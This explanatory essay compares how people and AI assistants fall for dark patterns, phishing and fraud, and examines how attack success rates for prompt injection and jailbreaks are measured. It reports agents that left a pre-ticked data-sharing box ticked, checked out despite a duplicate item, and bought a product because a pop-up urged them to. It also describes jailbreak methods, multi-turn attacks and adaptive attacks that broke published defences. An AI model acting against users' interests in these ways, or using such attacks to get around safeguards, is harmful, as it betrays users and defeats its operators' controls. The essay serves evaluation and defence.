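Tests of social pressure, such as a notice that thousands of other customers have chosen an item, have produced conflicting results. In Guo and colleagues' test, both the assistants and the human participants almost always ignored it. The assistants in Tang and colleagues' test all ignored it too. In Cuvin and colleagues' test, it misled people 17.7% of the time and the assistants between 60% and 94% of the time.

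In Guo and colleagues' example, a notice urges the visitor to start a free trial. The user has asked for something else, so the assistant can treat the offer as clutter and close it. Cuvin and colleagues chose tricks that bear on the task. In one, the user asks for the best air fryer, and a pop-up promotes a particular model as almost gone. The assistant has to choose a model, so the claim looks like evidence, and the request to buy "the best" gives it little else to go on. None of the teams tested this explanation, but it fits Tang and colleagues' observation that assistants often escaped a sales pitch by picking the first or cheapest item, without any sign of having recognised the trick.

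If that is right, an assistant is most vulnerable to persuasion that gives it a reason to do its job in a certain way. A refund assistant has to decide whether a customer deserves a refund, and almost everything a dishonest customer says bears on that decision. In the simulated shop in *TACT-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 failed more often when the customer had a worked-out story, which fits this explanation.

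### People skim and assistants press on

Tang and colleagues looked at why the assistants and the people failed. People skimmed, and several said they missed a clause about data collection because they were looking for things that stood out and it didn't. Others created an account they didn't need because websites usually ask for one.

The assistants often read the relevant text and carried on regardless. Two noted that a box agreeing to share the user's information was already ticked, and took this as a reason to leave it ticked. In another task, the website slipped a duplicate item into the basket. The assistant using Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed it and went to the checkout anyway, whereas 70% of people removed it. An assistant trained to finish tasks may avoid extra steps, even when those steps protect the user.

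Cuvin and colleagues found that better models widened this gap in some cases. Within one family of models, Qwen2.5-VL, the smallest version fell for 38.5% of the tricks and the largest for 73.7%. Part of this difference is probably an artifact of measurement, because the smallest version reached the user's goal in only 11.7% of tasks. An assistant that never reaches the checkout can't be tricked into buying a warranty there.

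An assistant, like a human clerk, may avoid being fooled only because it gets little done. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six assistants on TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites. On average, the assistants fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time, but the two most easily fooled, Skyvern and BrowserUse, were also among the best at completing tasks. Agent-E had the lowest rate, 12.1%, but in about two-thirds of its runs it both avoided the trick and failed the task. In recordings, weak assistants went round in circles or gave up before they reached the trap.

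Assistants don't fall for tricks only because they get lost. When Cuvin and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason at greater length before acting, the share of tricks it fell for rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, while the share of tasks it completed rose much less. In the air-fryer task, the model dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing when it had little room to reason. With more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later reconsidered it as a possible sign that the product was good, and bought the product. More reasoning made OpenAI's o3 neither better nor worse. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a reason to test newer models but not a reliable guide to how they will do.

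### Warning the assistant, or watching it

A warning banner cut employees' clicks by almost two-thirds, so a shop might try warning its assistant too. Cuvin and colleagues gave four assistants definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid these tricks, which reduced the tricks' success by an average of 12%. Using a second model to examine each page and point out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6%. Ersoy and colleagues told assistants exactly which trick was coming and how to avoid it, for instance by removing the warranty from the basket before paying, but the assistants still fell for it 43% of the time.

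The comparison with the banners is loose, because an employee who heeds a banner only has to leave an email alone, while an assistant has to get past the trick and finish the task. Consistent with this, Cuvin and colleagues found that warnings helped most against urgency and social pressure, which an assistant can ignore, and least against tricks that take several steps to get around.

Tang and colleagues also tested human supervision as a remedy. The same 22 people who had done half the tasks alone supervised Operator on the other half by watching recordings, which they could pause or reject. The average share of tricks avoided rose from 72% to about 85%. People working with the assistant did better than those working alone on ten of the 16 tasks and worse on two.

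When an assistant asks for confirmation, it passes the decision to someone who may be just as easy to fool. Operator had stopped to ask its user about five of the tricks, but human supervision was weakest on some of the tricks where Operator most needed it. Its supervisors avoided the trick only 33% of the time on tasks that hid information and 25% of the time on tasks that demanded an unnecessary account. Working alone, they had avoided the unnecessary account 40% of the time.

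Supervisors also looked at less of the page. Several examined only the product Operator had chosen and never saw the alternatives. Supervisors reported noticing anything manipulative slightly less often than people working alone. A manager who approves an assistant's refunds one by one could fall into the same habit, checking that each payment matches the customer's story but not whether the story is true.

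### A clerk can raise the alarm

Office workers have colleagues who can report a deception, but the comparison so far has considered only individual targets. The company Lain and colleagues studied gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and 4,260 of the participants used it at least once. About 10% of the reports on the study's fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

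The researchers used these speeds to estimate what would happen if criminals sent the same email to 100 people in a company of 1,000. Between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then delete the email from everyone else's inbox. In five months, staff reports uncovered 252 real mass phishing campaigns that had got through the company's filters. Many reports were false alarms, but an automatic second check dealt with most of them, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to examine.

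Among employees who took a dangerous step and saw no training page about their mistake, 6% reported the email straight away. People who have been fooled can therefore still alert their organization to an attack, though few did.

A clerk at a refund desk remembers a man who comes back with a second convincing story, and she may warn her colleagues about him without being asked. An assistant usually starts each conversation without any memory of the others, so the man's fifth attempt looks like his first. Operators can make up for some of this by keeping a record of refused claims and showing it to the assistant, or by giving it a tool for alerting staff, but somebody has to build these things.

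### Cheap retries and identical copies

The lack of memory matters because retries take little effort. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A program can make all 20 in a few minutes, unless the operator limits attempts or notices the pattern.

The same attack on the same assistant can have different outcomes, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. Cuvin and colleagues ran every task ten times for this reason, and found that models which reason at length tended either to avoid a trick entirely or to fall for it completely.

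A second difference is that copies of one assistant are more likely than human staff to fall for the same trick. Suppose one company has 1,000 clerks and another has 1,000 copies of an assistant, and on average each clerk or copy is fooled by 5% of fraudulent emails. A typical email might fool about 50 of the clerks, because they differ in experience, mood and suspicion. The copies share one model and one set of instructions, so in the extreme case one email in 20 would fool all of them and the rest would fool none. Although the average is the same, the second company could go months without a loss and then lose money through every copy on the same day.

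An attacker can also rehearse against a copy of an AI assistant, which he can't do with a human clerk. If the shop's assistant runs on a model that anyone can rent, he can test emails on his own copy, where nobody is watching, and send the shop only the version that worked. The rehearsal is imperfect because he can't see the shop's own instructions, tools and filters.

How easily an assistant is fooled depends on the software around the model. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two products on the same websites. With Browser Use, which reads both the page's code and a picture of the page, the model avoided 93% of pop-up advertisements but only 47% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. With Anthropic's own software, which uses only the picture, it avoided 66% of the pop-ups and 84% of the disguised advertisements. Browser Use could find a hard-to-see close button in the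 code, but when it marked out a disguised button, it could leave out the small label reading "Advertisement". Each figure comes from only about 30 attempts, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they suggest that a trick rehearsed on one product may fail on another that uses the same model.

Identical copies and easy retries also help the defender. Cuvin and colleagues could run 7,000 attempts on each assistant, while their 200 human participants completed 1,600 tasks in total. Lain and colleagues needed 15 months to send eight emails to each employee, and couldn't send the same one twice because people remember. A shop can test a new version of its assistant overnight against every fraud it knows of, including the CEO fraud that was too disruptive to try on staff. When it finds a fix, every copy receives it at once, whereas the training trials show how hard it is to make people less vulnerable.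 An assistant also doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift.

The shop would have to repeat the tests after every change, however small. Ersoy and colleagues altered one pop-up without changing its purpose, for example by replacing the words on its buttons with pictures of the words, which a clerk could still read. The three assistants that had coped with the original completed between 17% and 100% fewer tasks, depending on the assistant and the kind of change.

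### Which numbers can stand side by side

A comparison between people and assistants is sound when both face the same deception with the same instructions, and success is counted the same way. The tests by Guo, Tang and Cuvin and their colleagues come close to this, although they differ in what they count. Guo and colleagues left out attempts in which the person or assistant never responded to the trick, which removed 3.5% of the human attempts and up to 12.8% of an assistant's. They also recorded a failure when someone didn't click on a line that concealed an extra fee. People failed 82% of the time by that measure, though many shoppers would consider this normal shopping rather than being fooled.

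Ersoy and colleagues found that assistants fell for their tricks 41% of the time, but they have no matching figure for people. The reviewers who accepted the paper pointed this out, noting that the result would be less worrying if people fell for the tricks about as often. Ersoy and colleagues declined to compare their result with earlier studies of people because their websites and tricks were different. For the same reason, the 31% for Cuvin and colleagues' human participants doesn't show that assistants are a third easier to fool. Ersoy and colleagues replied that a proper baseline would need a representative group of people and a study that didn't put them on their guard.

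Comparing phishing click rates with jailbreak rates is even less sound, and doesn't show whether staff or assistants are easier to fool. An employee who clicks on a phishing link is the victim of an attack, but a user who jailbreaks an assistant is the attacker. Also, the 32% from Lain and colleagues is the share of people who clicked at least once in 15 months, while a jailbreak rate counts attempts or forbidden requests.

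Clicking a phishing link carries different risks for employees and assistants. An employee may then enter her password. An assistant routinely opens unfamiliar pages for its work and may have no password to give away. The danger for the assistant is prompt injection, which click counts don't measure.

Dark patterns avoid most of these problems, but they differ from refund fraud. A dark pattern is the work of a web designer who wants to sell something like a warranty, whereas a thief seeking a refund can listen to a refusal and change his story. A closer test would give clerks and assistants the same policy, order records and callers, some honest and some dishonest. It would then count the refunds each group wrongly paid and the genuine claims each wrongly refused.

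## What does an attack success rate measure?

In the summer of 2026, four different attack success rates appeared for the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through the chat succeeded, as did 3.77% of those hidden in content the assistant was processing. Anthropic, a competitor, reported rates of 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. All four figures may well be right, because the testers measured different things.

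### The choices behind the number

Suppose the shop wants to measure an attack success rate for its refund assistant. It starts with a set of goals for the attacker, such as 100 payments that the assistant should never make. It picks an attack method, such as a list of old tricks or a team of professionals. It fixes the target's configuration, meaning the model and its instructions, tools and filters. It also decides how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal, and it needs a judge, a person or a program, to decide which attempts worked.

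Any of these choices can change the result substantially. In tests by the technology company Cisco, attacks spread over several messages succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on (SC Media, *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*). The setting also matters. In Anthropic's February 2026 results, as described by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

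Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of α, the probability that a certain kind of attack would really succeed against a goal drawn from a certain population, which can't be observed directly. A comparison requires that the two probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each test estimates the probability it is meant to estimate (measurement validity).

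Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical example of incoherence. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Adding more patients to the trial wouldn't help, and a margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem. They find comparisons like this in well-known jailbreak studies, mostly because of how the researchers counted attempts.

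### From one attempt to many

The calculation that turned a 5% chance per false refund claim into 64% over 20 claims works for any numbers. If each of k independent attempts has probability p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Some attack success rates measure success within k attempts. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined introduced a jailbreak method that varied how the model picks its tokens. The researchers sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 answers per forbidden request. A scoring program chose the most promising answer, and the judge ruled on that one. The researchers sampled only one answer per request for the older method used as a comparison. On Llama 2 13B, an old Meta model, the new method scored 89% and the older one 31%, and the researchers concluded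 that theirs was more effective.

A request with only a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The new method may still have been better, but this comparison couldn't show it.

To test repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The original study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, allowing about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but plain repetition did about as well as the best method and better than most. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the lesson about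 counting still applies. The researchers recommend that anyone who reports success within k attempts also report what k plain repetitions achieve.

Attack success rates with the same label can be calculated differently. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. Suppose an attack has two versions, one that works only on the first five of ten requests and one that works only on the other five. The first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

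### Uneven targets

The formula is exact for a single goal, but a published rate is an average over many goals, and that average doesn't determine the success rate after k attempts. For example, two refund assistants, each tested on ten fraudulent claims, could both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. The first has a 20% chance of falling for each claim on each attempt, while the second always falls for two of the claims and never for the other eight. After 49 attempts at each claim, the first has almost certainly paid all ten, while the second has paid only two.

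Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. As randomness increased, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, but the success rate within 49 attempts rose. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

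Anthropic's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show the effect in a current model. They come from a benchmark of hidden instructions that builds on the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 37.6%, of cases. The reported figure for 15 attempts is 20.0%. A mixture of more and less vulnerable scenarios would produce this result. In a simplified example, if each attempt had a 14% chance in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the single-attempt rate would be 3.1% and the rate within 15 attempts about 20%.

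Anthropic's test of assistants that operate a computer is a more extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning. All the successes came from one scenario, whereas about nine would have been broken at least once if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. An operator whose assistant never does similar tasks has little to fear from these particular attacks, but the problem is serious if the assistant does them all day, so the 0.54% average is a poor guide to the risk in either case.

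The formula's error also grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (November 2025) describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

So if the attempts are independent, putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate for k attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may exceed that limit, because his tenth attempt is better than his first. The only safe way to find the rate for k attempts is to make k attempts and count. The kind of attempt also matters, since trying 15 different attacks isn't the same as trying one attack 15 times. The prompt-injection rates in the AI risk tracker that Gray Swan launched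 in December 2026 cover 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

Counting attempts and counting scenarios can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a safeguard helped. When Anthropic switched on an extra filter for Claude Mythos 5 in its coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

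### When the judge is wrong

Someone has to decide whether each attack worked, and in large tests it is usually another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what the judge's mistakes do to the result of a test with one attempt per goal:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

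Suppose the true success rate of attacks on an assistant (α) is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks (its TPR) but also counts 5% of failed ones as successes (its FPR). Out of 1,000 attacks, ten succeed and the judge recognises nine of them. The other 990 fail, but the judge counts about 50 of those as successes. The reported rate is therefore 5.85%, almost six times the true one, and about 85% of the counted successes are false positives. If the developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate only falls to about 5.4%, and it would still be 5% if no attack succeeded.

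False positives matter most when real successes are rare, so a judge that was good enough for the poorly defended models of 2023 may be useless for a well-defended one today. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true success rate, α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but a small error in the FPR can change the result a lot. If the judge's true FPR was 4% instead of 5%, the same reported rate of 5.85% would mean that α was 2.2%, more than double the estimate with an FPR of 5%.

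The judge's errors can also differ from one target to another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each with an α of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about both. On average, the judge scores the first system at 60% and the second at 46%. This happens if it recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures on the first system's answers, but 76% and 16% on the second's. The judge then overestimates the first system's success rate and underestimates the second's.

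They found cases of this in published work. One team noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. In the same team's results, which of two other Claude models had the higher attack success rate depended on the judge. The rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

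An attack's success is easier to judge when the attacker wants an action instead of an answer. People can disagree about whether a reply gives real help with a weapon, but a shop's payment records show whether a refund went to the wrong card. When Anthropic tests assistants that use a browser, a program in each simulated environment checks whether the attack achieved its aim.

### Harmless requests on the forbidden list

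Even with a perfect judge, a test is unreliable if its goals are badly chosen. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2 were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. But the study that introduced the requests had found that models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first attempt, without any jailbreak, and with as many as 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found a simpler explanation than unsafe models, which is that many of the requests did not clearly break the policies. The adult-content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering them. For requests about political activities, the original study had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,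 despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with OpenAI's policy, they found that complying with one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Several only asked whether the model was able to help with something forbidden.

The 83% success rate for plain repetition on Llama 2 comes from the same 160 requests, so it is good evidence about how to count attempts but not about how dangerous Llama 2 was.

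A shop could easily count permitted behavior as a successful attack. If its policy allows refunds without a receipt but its tester lists "obtains a refund without a receipt" as an attack goal, the assistant will fail the test by following the policy.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories of harm. If a model has a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech, its defenses against adult content may be weaker, or the tester may have written easier requests for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They would accept the comparison if both sets of requests came from what real users ask, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of harm happens in use.

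### Attackers who adapt

The attack method makes the largest difference in the tests of twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite as a warning. Those tests come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that developers usually test defences in one of two inadequate ways. They either use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models or run a general-purpose attack program that isn't tailored to the defence and uses little computing power.

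An adaptive attacker repeatedly proposes attacks, sees how the target and its defences respond, and revises the most promising ones. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways. In one, a language model rewrote the attacks and a selection process kept the best. In another, they trained the attacking model by rewarding it for getting closer to its goal. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

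The tested defences were of four kinds: extra instructions to the model, training on examples of attacks, filters, and checks that depend on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% (Nasr and colleagues' own run) | Above 95% |
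| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Almost no attacks missed (developers' figure) | Got past it in every case |

The other defences did little better. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which were meant to stop jailbreaks, let through 98% and 100% of attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. A defence called MELON runs each task twice, the second time with a different request in place of the user's, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

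Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against some adaptive attacks, so the word "adaptive" in a report doesn't guarantee a hard test. The difficulty depends on how much the attackers knew and how long they kept trying.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take, which some other tests try to measure. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, when testing filters, let them see the filter's confidence score. A rate of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the attacks a shop receives would work. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the twelve.

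A low success rate under adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only that these particular attackers failed. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure combines many attempts, since one success by any competitor was enough.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic has stopped reporting one benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained an automated attacker because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. Nasr and colleagues add that developers often use known attacks to build the defence, in which case a test on similar attacks mostly measures how well the model learned those examples.

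A longer list of attacks isn't necessarily a harder test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attacker found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. This is probably because the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in thousands of wordings.

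Against the same researchers' own defence, standard attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts, while attackers who revised their work about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. These figures differ in more than whether the attacks were adaptive. The first is a share of attempts across a general test, while the second is the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded within about 250 attempts, and the researchers had chosen those tasks because the unprotected model was already weak there.

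Adaptive tests make it harder to compare models fairly, because an attacker that has practised on one company's models may be better at fooling those than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in using results from a Gray Swan attack program to compare models, because the program trained against Claude models. Anthropic makes a similar exception for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its comparison, because it was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, the attack program practised on earlier models before attacking the new ones, which could make a new model look better than it would against an attacker that had practised on it directly.

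### The model or the product

A tester can attack a model alone or the product a customer uses, with its filters, permissions and monitoring. Anthropic did both in its browser test, where professional attackers made ten attempts against assistants in each of 129 simulated environments. When Claude Opus 4.8 used extended reasoning without added safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 81 environments. Anthropic then added protections called auto mode. One part checks what the assistant reads for planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.08%.

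The two figures differ by a factor of about 400, and both are useful. The first shows how well the model's training alone protects it from attacks, which its developer needs to know to improve it. No user of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the tests ran, faces that level of risk, because Cowork always has at least some of the safeguards on. But a shop that rents the model and builds its own refund assistant may have no such protections unless it adds them, so the 0.08% wouldn't apply to it.

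Safeguards can also hide differences between models. Without them, 29.7% of the attempts in this test succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Claude Opus 5. With auto mode, none succeeded against either. A buyer who saw only the results for the protected products would think the two models equally hard to fool, and would discover the difference only if an attacker got past the filters. Nasr and colleagues got past other filters, which is a reason to test separately whether attackers can do the same here after they have had time to practise on the complete product.

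Comparisons between companies often mix bare models with models protected by safeguards. In the benchmark that gave 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it could test its rivals' models only through their public services, which may have filters. If OpenAI's service filtered the attacks, the gap between the bare models is larger than these figures show.

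A measured success rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. With auto mode on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in all 129 environments. If those environments were a random sample of the situations an assistant meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of situations, at 95% confidence. But they weren't a random sample, because Anthropic selected them to make sure the assistant always saw the attack.

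## How often do jailbreaks succeed against current assistants?

Researchers who automated jailbreaks in 2023 and 2024 got leading models to answer most, and sometimes nearly all, forbidden requests. Yi Zeng and colleagues had a program reword requests using persuasion methods people use on each other, such as appeals to authority. They reported success rates above 92% within ten tries per request against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Anay Mehrotra and colleagues had one model write a set of prompts, keep the most promising and revise them after each refusal. This method, called tree of attacks, succeeded on more than 80% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo.

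Other programs searched for strings of characters that, when added to a request, made a model comply. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that these strings were meaningless, so a filter that looks for improbable text could easily catch them.

The old methods work much less often on some newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried persuasion and tree search on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Persuasion worked on 0.4% to 7.6% of requests, depending on the model, and tree search on 5.0% to 8.8%. The fall from 92% doesn't measure how much the whole field has improved, because the requests, judges and number of tries differ from those in the earlier studies, and Anthropic's models tend to be harder to jailbreak than most.

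Simple disguises, such as writing a request in code or putting it in a stock role-play, now almost never work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Franco made 46,956 such attempts on each model, and 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

Attackers have improved too. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes small models that researchers trained, through rewards, to find inputs that make other models misbehave. Some have only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but can jailbreak much larger models. Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can now plan a jailbreak and conduct the whole conversation by themselves.

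### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco's figures for Grok 4.1 Fast come from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison the company published in May 2026. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models (ones customers can use but not download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in total, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could change tactics over several messages.

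The success rate of single-message jailbreak prompts ranged from 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% against Amazon's Nova Micro. For attacks carried out over a conversation, it ranged from 7.89% against Nova 2 Lite, also from Amazon, to 88.30% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off.

The two tests ranked the models differently. When the attacker had one message, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time, about the same as for Opus 4.5. In conversations, they succeeded 24.68% of the time, more than twice the 11.16% for Opus 4.5. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% with one message to 73.35% in conversations. Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of the single-message prompts but did best in conversations.

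All three Amazon models had much lower attack success rates in conversations than with single prompts. Persistence can't explain this. An attacker who may send ten messages can stop after one, so extra messages shouldn't make attacks less effective. The difference more likely arose because the two tests used different prompts. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and its single prompts may have worked unusually well against Amazon's models. Different prompts may also explain part of the rise for GPT-5.4.

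Small differences between models in the conversation test could be due to chance. With 466 attacks, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because Cisco made nearly five attacks in a typical conversation and attacks within a conversation aren't fully independent. The results are too imprecise to rank most of the Claude models, whose rates ran from 11.16% to 16.20%, but they do show that GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, which both had rates of about 12%.

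Success depended more on the model than on the attacker's approach. Averaged over all 15 models, role-play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and starting innocently then escalating succeeded least often, at 20.04%. For each approach, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The successes also vary in seriousness. Single prompts succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. The success rate counts an obscene reply as much as instructions for violence. In conversations, 61.33% of 75 attacks about murder succeeded, but only 3.70% of 54 about bomb threats did. Cisco used its own labelling process to decide what counted as a success, and Conley and Chang don't report how often the judges agreed.

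Cisco sells security products, and Conley and Chang suggest that buyers commission tests of this kind before they approve a model. That commercial interest is a reason for another team to repeat the work, particularly the labelling, but it doesn't explain why some models did much better than others in the same test.

### The same requests, attacked in several ways

Franco's study, first published in June 2026 and later revised, has a much longer list of goals: 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. To avoid refusals, the researchers used an uncensored model running on their own computers to write most of the attacks.

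The persuasion method gives the attacker one rewording per request and no feedback. Tree search gives it three rounds, and in each round it can write three variations on up to four prompts, for at most 36 prompts per request. Franco also used PAIR, which makes eight parallel attempts and revises the prompt in each one after every refusal, but he ran it on only part of the list and not at all on Fable 5.1. PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of the requests he tried against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% of those he tried against Fable 5.

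A fast scoring program flagged possible successes, and five models from different companies then judged them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them approved almost everything, which in effect left the decision to a single vote.

The results still depend heavily on the voting rule. When Franco combined persuasion and tree search, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% if four were needed and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the hardest to jailbreak under every rule. Opus 4.8 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but harder when three or more were needed. All these rates may be too low, because the judges never saw successes that the scoring program had missed.

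Fable 5 has an advantage partly because it answers less often. It returned text in 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't contain harmful help. When Franco counted only attempts that received a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. He concludes that Fable 5's lead under tree search comes largely from its refusals.

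An attack that gets an empty reply has still failed, though, and the adjusted rates cover different prompts for each model because the models didn't all answer the same ones. The adjustment made little difference for persuasion, where Fable 5's rate was still clearly lowest at 0.7%, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst overall, but Franco had switched to a newer attacking model before testing it. He argues that a stronger attacker would have raised every success rate, whereas tree search succeeded only about half as often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. This isn't conclusive, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its one prompt, so a better writer could improve persuasion more than tree search. Franco trusts the direction of the change but not its size. He hasn't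 attacked Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

The three models also failed on different kinds of request. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded on 9.2% of attempts to get cybersecurity help from Opus 4.8, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did far worse on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. An operator worried about malware would rank these models differently from one worried about manipulation.

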